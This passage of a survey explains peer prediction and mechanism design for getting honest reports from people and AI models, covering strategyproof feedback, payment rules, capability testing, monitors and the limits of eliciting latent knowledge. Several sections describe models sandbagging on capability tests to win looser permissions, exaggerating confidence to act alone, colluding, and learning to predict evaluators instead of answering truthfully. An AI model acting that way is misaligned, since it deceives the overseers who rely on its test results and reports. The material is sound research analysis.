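A model that knows the right answer, and also knows that its peers have it wrong, can raise its score by repeating their mistake. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a participant's only private information is its own answer.

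Such knowledge seems to be common. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that when five open models were uncertain, they predicted other models' answers better than they identified the truth. No way of combining the models' answers consistently improved accuracy. Prelec's idea did badly on a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where the answer that was less popular than predicted was right 80% of the time. His idea works only when a minority knows the truth and expects the majority to miss it, and groups of language models rarely seem to contain such a minority.

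Models sometimes agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a correlation as high as 0.35. A score based on mutual predictability could reward this kind of agreement too.

Adding more models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more mistakes when they have the same developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. A group of the best current models may therefore be less varied than it appears.

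Neither study tested the score that Qiu and colleagues use. An expert that reads long explanations might learn that a careful account of a common mistake predicts other models' wrong answers, as in the puzzle about the circles. The negative correlation on general knowledge suggests that this doesn't happen reliably, at least with the models tested.

### Follow-ups in 2026

No independent team seems to have published a replication of these experiments. The closest relative is Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, who use the same log-ratio to decide how strongly each model trains on an answer. Three small models answer a maths problem in turn, each reading the previous answers, and the last answer stands for the group's. Let r be the amount by which a model's own answer raises its log-probability for the group's answer. The model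 then trains on its own answer with weight

1/(1 + e^(r/3))

An answer with r = 3 gets a weight of 0.27, and one with r = −3 gets 0.73. Feng and colleagues describe this as correcting the answers that fit the group least. But training on an answer makes it more probable, so the formula as printed reinforces those answers the most. Average accuracy still rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three maths tests, perhaps because of other parts of the procedure, such as training each epoch's last model on the group's answer. The models had also trained on the test questions, though without the answers, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

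*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang et al., 2026) applies peer prediction to the documents that a language model summarises. The system splits a draft summary into claims, works out each source's position on every claim, and scores each source by how informatively it agrees with the others across many claims. It then drops the unreliable sources and rewrites the summary. Jiang et al. report better accuracy and more resistance to manipulation. Under this kind of rule, a source that always takes the same position gains nothing from agreeing with others, but several sources that repeat the same false story might still raise one another's scores.

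## Truthful reports from people and models with their own aims

Peer prediction assumes that an informant cares only about the score. Many also care about the consequences of their reports, such as an agent that exaggerates its confidence to get permission to act alone. People who give feedback for training want the finished model to suit them, and a model under evaluation may benefit if its developers misjudge it.

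### Two departments and one assistant

Suppose a company fine-tunes one assistant for its legal and sales departments. The assistant can write in a cautious or a chatty style, and each department rates both styles from 0 to 1.

| | Cautious | Chatty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sales | 0.4 | 1 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The program maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty with β = 0.1, starting from a model that uses each style half the time. The final odds of the chatty style are e^(0.2/0.1), or 7.4 to 1, so the assistant is chatty 88% of the time. This is a sensible compromise, because sales cares much more about the style than legal does.

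Now suppose legal claims to rate the chatty style 0. The average for that style falls to 0.5, and the assistant becomes cautious 88% of the time. By its true ratings, legal's satisfaction rises from 0.82 to 0.98, while sales' satisfaction falls from 0.93 to 0.47. Sales loses almost three times as much as legal gains. Legal's lie is hard to catch because legal does prefer the cautious style and is only exaggerating how strongly.

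Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, prove that this problem is general. They study training that maximises the groups' total satisfaction minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model, and they assume that the trained model can still produce every possible text. If a group likes some texts more than others and rates every text above zero, it can always do better than telling the truth by understating its rating of the text it likes least, whatever the other groups report. A group whose lowest rating is already zero can't do this, but they show that for smooth penalties, such as the KL penalty, some other misreport usually benefits it. Honesty is certain to be a best strategy only for a group that likes all texts equally.

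### Charging each group for its influence

The proposed remedy charges each group for the harm its report does to the others. This charge is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, of which the second-price auction is a simple case.

To set legal's payment, the program first trains a model on sales' ratings alone and scores it by sales' satisfaction minus the KL penalty. It then scores the model trained on both departments' reports in the same way, and legal pays the difference. The penalty here uses β = 0.2 because maximising the average rating with β = 0.1 is the same as maximising the total with β = 0.2. The model trained for sales alone scores 0.871, while the joint model scores 0.863 if legal is honest and 0.406 if legal lies.

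| Legal's report | Legal's satisfaction | Payment | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.824 | 0.008 | 0.816 |
| Chatty rated 0 | 0.976 | 0.465 | 0.511 |

Lying now costs legal far more than legal gains from it. Sun and colleagues prove that with this payment, reporting honestly is a best strategy whatever the others report, and that an honest group never ends up worse off than with no model and no charge. For common penalties, including KL, they prove that any payment rule that makes honesty a best strategy must charge the same amounts, apart from a sum that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the program's estimate of each rating can be off by up to ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its ratings.

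Calculating the payment takes a lot of computation, because each group requires an extra training run that leaves it out. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The program can reuse models saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but loses the strict guarantee. It can also stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may mean the company has to pay some groups.

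They tested the payments on Llama-2 7B with pairs of simulated groups. Each group was a reward model. In one pair, for example, one model rewarded harmless replies and the other rewarded funny ones. A group gained by overstating its size or its disagreement with the other group when there were no payments, but honest reporting was the best strategy in every setting once payments were added. The experiment compared a limited set of blended models instead of retraining for every report. The results confirm the calculation on real model outputs, but because the groups were simulated, they don't show how people would respond to such payments.

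### Honest feedback without payments

Charging people for their influence on a model suits a company that sells fine-tuning to a few large customers, but a developer can hardly charge the annotators who provide ordinary feedback. Standard preference training also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), when annotators' tastes differ in ways the reward model doesn't capture, training implicitly combines them by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. An annotator can then help her favourite answer by marking down its closest rival, even if she thinks the rival is good.

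Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what a developer can achieve without payments. A method is strategyproof if honest labelling is a best strategy for every labeller, whatever the others do. They show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In a case they construct for one of these methods, a single labeller claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. This reduces average satisfaction almost to zero, although a much better policy exists.

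Strategyproof methods have a serious drawback of their own. With k labellers, any such method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, however much data it has. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. In the first case everyone else may hate the result, and in the second both options may be nearly worthless to everyone.

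These are worst cases, and real labellers who agree about most things would lose much less. The theorem also no longer applies if a developer can rule out certain patterns of preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as humour and length, and that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Their method estimates every labeller's weights from the comparisons, then takes the median weight for each feature.

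Suppose five labellers weight humour at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.42 and the median is 0.3. If the last labeller claims a weight of 5, the average rises to 1.24, but the median stays at 0.3. She could shift the median only by claiming less than 0.3, which would move it further from the 0.9 she wants.

Because the estimates are uncertain, the method judges each policy by the least favourable weights that fit the data, and a small incentive to misreport remains. The bound on this incentive shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound on lost satisfaction is roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers, multiplied by factors for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases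 the second, so n must grow faster than k² for the bound to approach zero. The assumption about features is also demanding, because more thorough replies are usually longer.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists less manipulable voting rules and more detailed feedback among the other defences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that such voting rules can make manipulation harder but can't rule it out. *Users as Annotators* (2025) deals with unvetted members of the public. Each user sees replies from a stronger and a weaker model, and a preference for the stronger model's reply is treated as a sign of a good annotator. This should catch careless users, but a user with an agenda could still choose the better reply on most topics and misreport her preference on the one she wants to influence.

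### When the informant is the model

A developer who wants an honest report from a model faces further problems. The developer doesn't know what the model wants or what it can do, and the model acts as well as reports. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary working paper from September, build these problems into a general theory. In their framework, a model's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take and what it knows or will be able to find out. The interaction has four steps:

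1. The designer commits to a rule that turns reports into instructions and rewards.
2. The model makes a report about its type. This can be a statement, but it can also be a test score or a record of past behaviour.
3. The rule tells the model what to do and sets a reward for each action. A reward of minus infinity stands for a ban.
4. The model learns more about its situation and then acts.

The rule has to make both honesty and obedience worthwhile. It must also deter a model from combining dishonesty with disobedience, for instance by pretending to be weak to get loose permissions and then using them for something the designer didn't want.

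A model can hide an ability but can't fake one, just as a strong programmer can fail a coding test on purpose but a weak one can't pass it by wanting to. This helps the designer, because a high score proves that the model has the ability. A low score may come from a weak model or from a strong one that is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

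Their revelation principle simplifies the search for a good rule. A designer can match the result of any complicated rule with one under which the model reports its type honestly and then follows its instructions. Suppose that under some elaborate testing scheme, an able model does best by failing the third test and then using only the search tool. The designer can instead ask the model whether it is able. If it says yes, the new rule gives it the same rewards as if it had failed the third test and tells it to use only the search tool. The model has no reason to lie, because it could already have acted like another type under the old scheme and would have done no better.

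The revelation principle lets a designer work out what is possible by considering only rules that make honest reporting an equilibrium. It doesn't make models honest, and it establishes only that honesty is one equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues leave removing bad equilibria, including collusion, to later work.

### When capability tests can screen for bad aims

Developers already decide how widely to release a model by testing its capabilities. Bergemann and colleagues use a simple model to show that whether this can also protect against bad aims depends on how aims vary with ability. For example, suppose an agent buys parts for a company, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. The agent sees the right amount but wants to spend b pounds more. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount, and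 the company can set a spending limit. A tight limit prevents overspending but also blocks large orders that the company needs. If the company knew b, the best limit would be the smaller of £1,000 − b and the largest order the agent can handle.

In the first case, abler agents have better aims. A weak agent can handle orders of up to £600 and overspends by £400, so its best limit is £600. A strong agent can handle any order and overspends by £100, so its best limit is £900. The company can set these limits by testing the agents, because the strong agent would only lose by pretending to be weak, and the weak agent can't pass the harder test. Testing therefore works as well as knowing each agent's aims.

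Now suppose that more capable agents have worse aims. A weak agent can handle £800 and overspends by £100, so its best limit is £800. A strong agent overspends by £400, so its best limit is £600. If the company sets these limits, the strong agent fails the test on purpose to get the higher one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the company can then do no better than give every agent the same limit, which makes the test useless. If the two kinds of agent are equally common, the best single limit is about £708, which is too low for the weak agent and too high for the strong one.

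In general, honest testing requires that permissions never become stricter as measured ability rises. Safety policies that add restrictions when a model passes a dangerous-capability test break this rule, and so reward sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The analysis also assumes that the designer already knows how a model's aims vary with its ability, which nobody knows for current models.

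### Two agents that check each other

With several agents, the designer can score each report against the others, as in peer prediction. An example from Bergemann and colleagues can be told as a story about a bridge that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Two agents inspect it. Neither finds a fault if the bridge is sound, and exactly one does if it is faulty, with each agent equally likely to find it. The company wants both agents to vote to open the bridge if it is sound and to close it otherwise, but each agent always prefers to vote to open it.

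An agent that finds a fault knows that the other found none. An agent that finds nothing thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other found nothing either. The rule treats each report as a forecast with these probabilities and scores it as

2 × (probability given to the other's actual report) − (sum of the squared probabilities)

This is a proper scoring rule closely related to the Brier penalty. For a report of "no fault", the squared probabilities are 4/9 and 1/9, which add up to 5/9, so the report scores 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 if the other agent also reports no fault.

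| Report | Other reports no fault | Other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that finds nothing has an expected score of 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 if it tells the truth and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 if it lies. An agent that finds a fault has an expected score of 1 if it tells the truth and 7/9 if it lies. In both cases, telling the truth raises the expected score by 2/9.

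The score encourages truthful reports, but it does not offset the agents' wish to open the bridge. The rule therefore deducts 1 point whenever it requires an agent to vote for opening, which cancels what the agent gains from that vote. It also bans any vote that departs from the instructions. The score is then the only incentive that affects the report, and the company gets the right decision every time.

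Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can produce any feasible behaviour this way, as long as different types of agent always have different beliefs about the other agents. The proof assumes that rewards are free and unbounded, which is more realistic for numbers in a training program than for a company's payments to its employees. If two types have almost the same beliefs, honesty scores only slightly higher than lying, so the designer must multiply the scores until the difference outweighs anything the agent could gain from lying. In practice, larger scores don't always create stronger incentives. For example, GRPO's normalisation cancels any common multiple.

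The designer must also know each type's preferences and beliefs, which Qiu and colleagues had an expert model estimate. Besides the honest equilibrium, the bridge example has a bad one in which one agent always reports a fault and the other never does. Neither gains by switching alone, because the first agent's payoff would drop from 1 to 7/9 and the second's from 1/9 to −1. Their reports then carry no information, and the bridge never opens.

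### Coupled rewards and a weak monitor

Competition can also correct agents' biases when the designer doesn't know what those biases are. Suppose two agents each choose a number that should equal some true value, but their preferred numbers differ from it by b₁ and b₂. The designer knows only how the two biases are related, for instance that they are always equal and opposite. Rewarding agreement alone would fail for the same reason as in the Canberra game. Bergemann and colleagues instead make the rewards depend on the gap between the two numbers. At the only equilibrium, this gap is η(b₂ − b₁), where η is a small constant chosen by the designer. The designer can therefore calculate the difference between the biases from the gap, and then each bias from the known relation, which lets the rewards cancel both.

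If the biases are 0.2 and −0.2, each agent is off by 0.2 without these rewards. With η = 0.1, each is off by only 0.02. A smaller η would reduce the errors further, but it would also shrink the gap used to identify the biases, and in practice small random errors could hide it. If the two biases can vary independently, the gap no longer identifies them, and Bergemann and colleagues do not resolve that case.

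The paper's last example has a weak monitor that can't do the task itself but can tell how biased a stronger agent is, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. The monitor also has a bias of its own. Giving it more power over the agent always benefits the monitor, but not always the human, because a monitor that can set any reward makes the agent act on the monitor's bias instead. For example, suppose the monitor has a bias of 0.1, and the agent has a bias of 0.3 with probability p and otherwise none. By the paper's formulas, the best arrangement for the human depends on p. If p is below about 9%, the monitor should only be able to approve or block the agent. If p is between 9% and 12%, the monitor should choose the permitted actions, and if p is higher, it should have full control of the rewards.

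A restricted menu does better than all of these. Each item on it cancels one possible bias of the agent, so an honest monitor picks the item that makes the agent do exactly what the human wants. To keep the monitor honest, every item also offers the agent a reward for certain extreme actions. The agent takes one of these actions only if the monitor has picked the wrong item, and the result is so far from what the monitor wants that the monitor is better off being honest. The designer only needs to know a limit on the monitor's bias.

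In theory this gives the human a perfect result, but an honest mistake can trigger the extreme action. In the spending example, if the monitor's bias could be as large as £100, the extreme action would have to be above £1,558. A monitor that underestimated the agent's bias by £50 would cause the agent to spend that much in the 5% of cases where the right amount was between £950 and £1,000.

### Eliciting honesty and training it

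These rules all take the agent's aims as given and set rewards to suit them. A person has aims before the designer sets any rewards, but training forms a model's aims, and the rewards are part of that training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) makes this objection to using mechanism design to get honest answers from a model. An auction reveals what a bidder thinks a painting is worth because the winner gets the painting, but a deployed language model usually gets nothing for an honest answer. Its developers therefore need training that leaves it honest even when no reward follows.

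Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives the value that the model considers most likely. They show that if feedback is always right, a model earns the most reward in training by answering honestly. But other rules can earn just as much. In their example, a model learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer's labels are right throughout training. The model may learn to report whether the code is correct, or it may become what they call an evaluation simulator and predict what the engineer would say. Both rules give the same answers until the model meets code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

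Their impossibility theorem has four conditions:

- The training reward depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in at least one other situation.
- The training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in the training situations.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. A companion theorem shows that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every agent that stays optimal however the situation changes is an evaluation simulator. The framework also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes, and that each question is about the value of one variable.

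The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It proves that perfect feedback can't guarantee honesty, but not that dishonesty is likely. The result depends mostly on the fourth condition, which real training probably doesn't meet exactly, because networks learn some rules more easily than others. Nobody knows whether that favours honesty. Developers could also break the condition on purpose by basing feedback on what happens inside the network as well as on its answers, which Friedl and colleagues name as a direction for future work. Still, the theorem identifies a real gap in methods that reward only answers, because a good score in training can't show which rule the model has learned.

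Bergemann and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They say that a model's "preferences" may be just a compact description of coherent behaviour, and they don't claim that it has desires. Economists describe shoppers in the same way, by the choices they make. If a model chooses consistently, it acts as if it were maximising something, and a designer can use that regularity without knowing how the network produces the choices. Bergemann and colleagues cite studies in which GPT models' choices often passed standard tests of consistency and larger models chose more consistently than smaller ones. They expect commercial pressure to make models' choices more consistent still. They also point out that a model needn't understand a test to behave strategically, because training can remove the misbehaviour that testers catch and leave the rest.

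This is a good answer to the complaint that a model has no preferences at all, but not to Friedl and colleagues' concern that the same choices in training can come from rules that lead to different choices later. The difficulty is greatest for peer scoring and coupled rewards. Applying those rewards during training changes the preferences that the calculation treats as fixed, and if the designer applies them after training, the model may have no preference for them. Spending limits and other permissions are less affected, because they restrict what a model can do whatever its preferences. Even so, the argument for testing holds only if a model prefers looser limits and behaves consistently in the test and afterwards. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that measured preferences can change with the prompt, so a rule that works under one set of instructions may fail under another.
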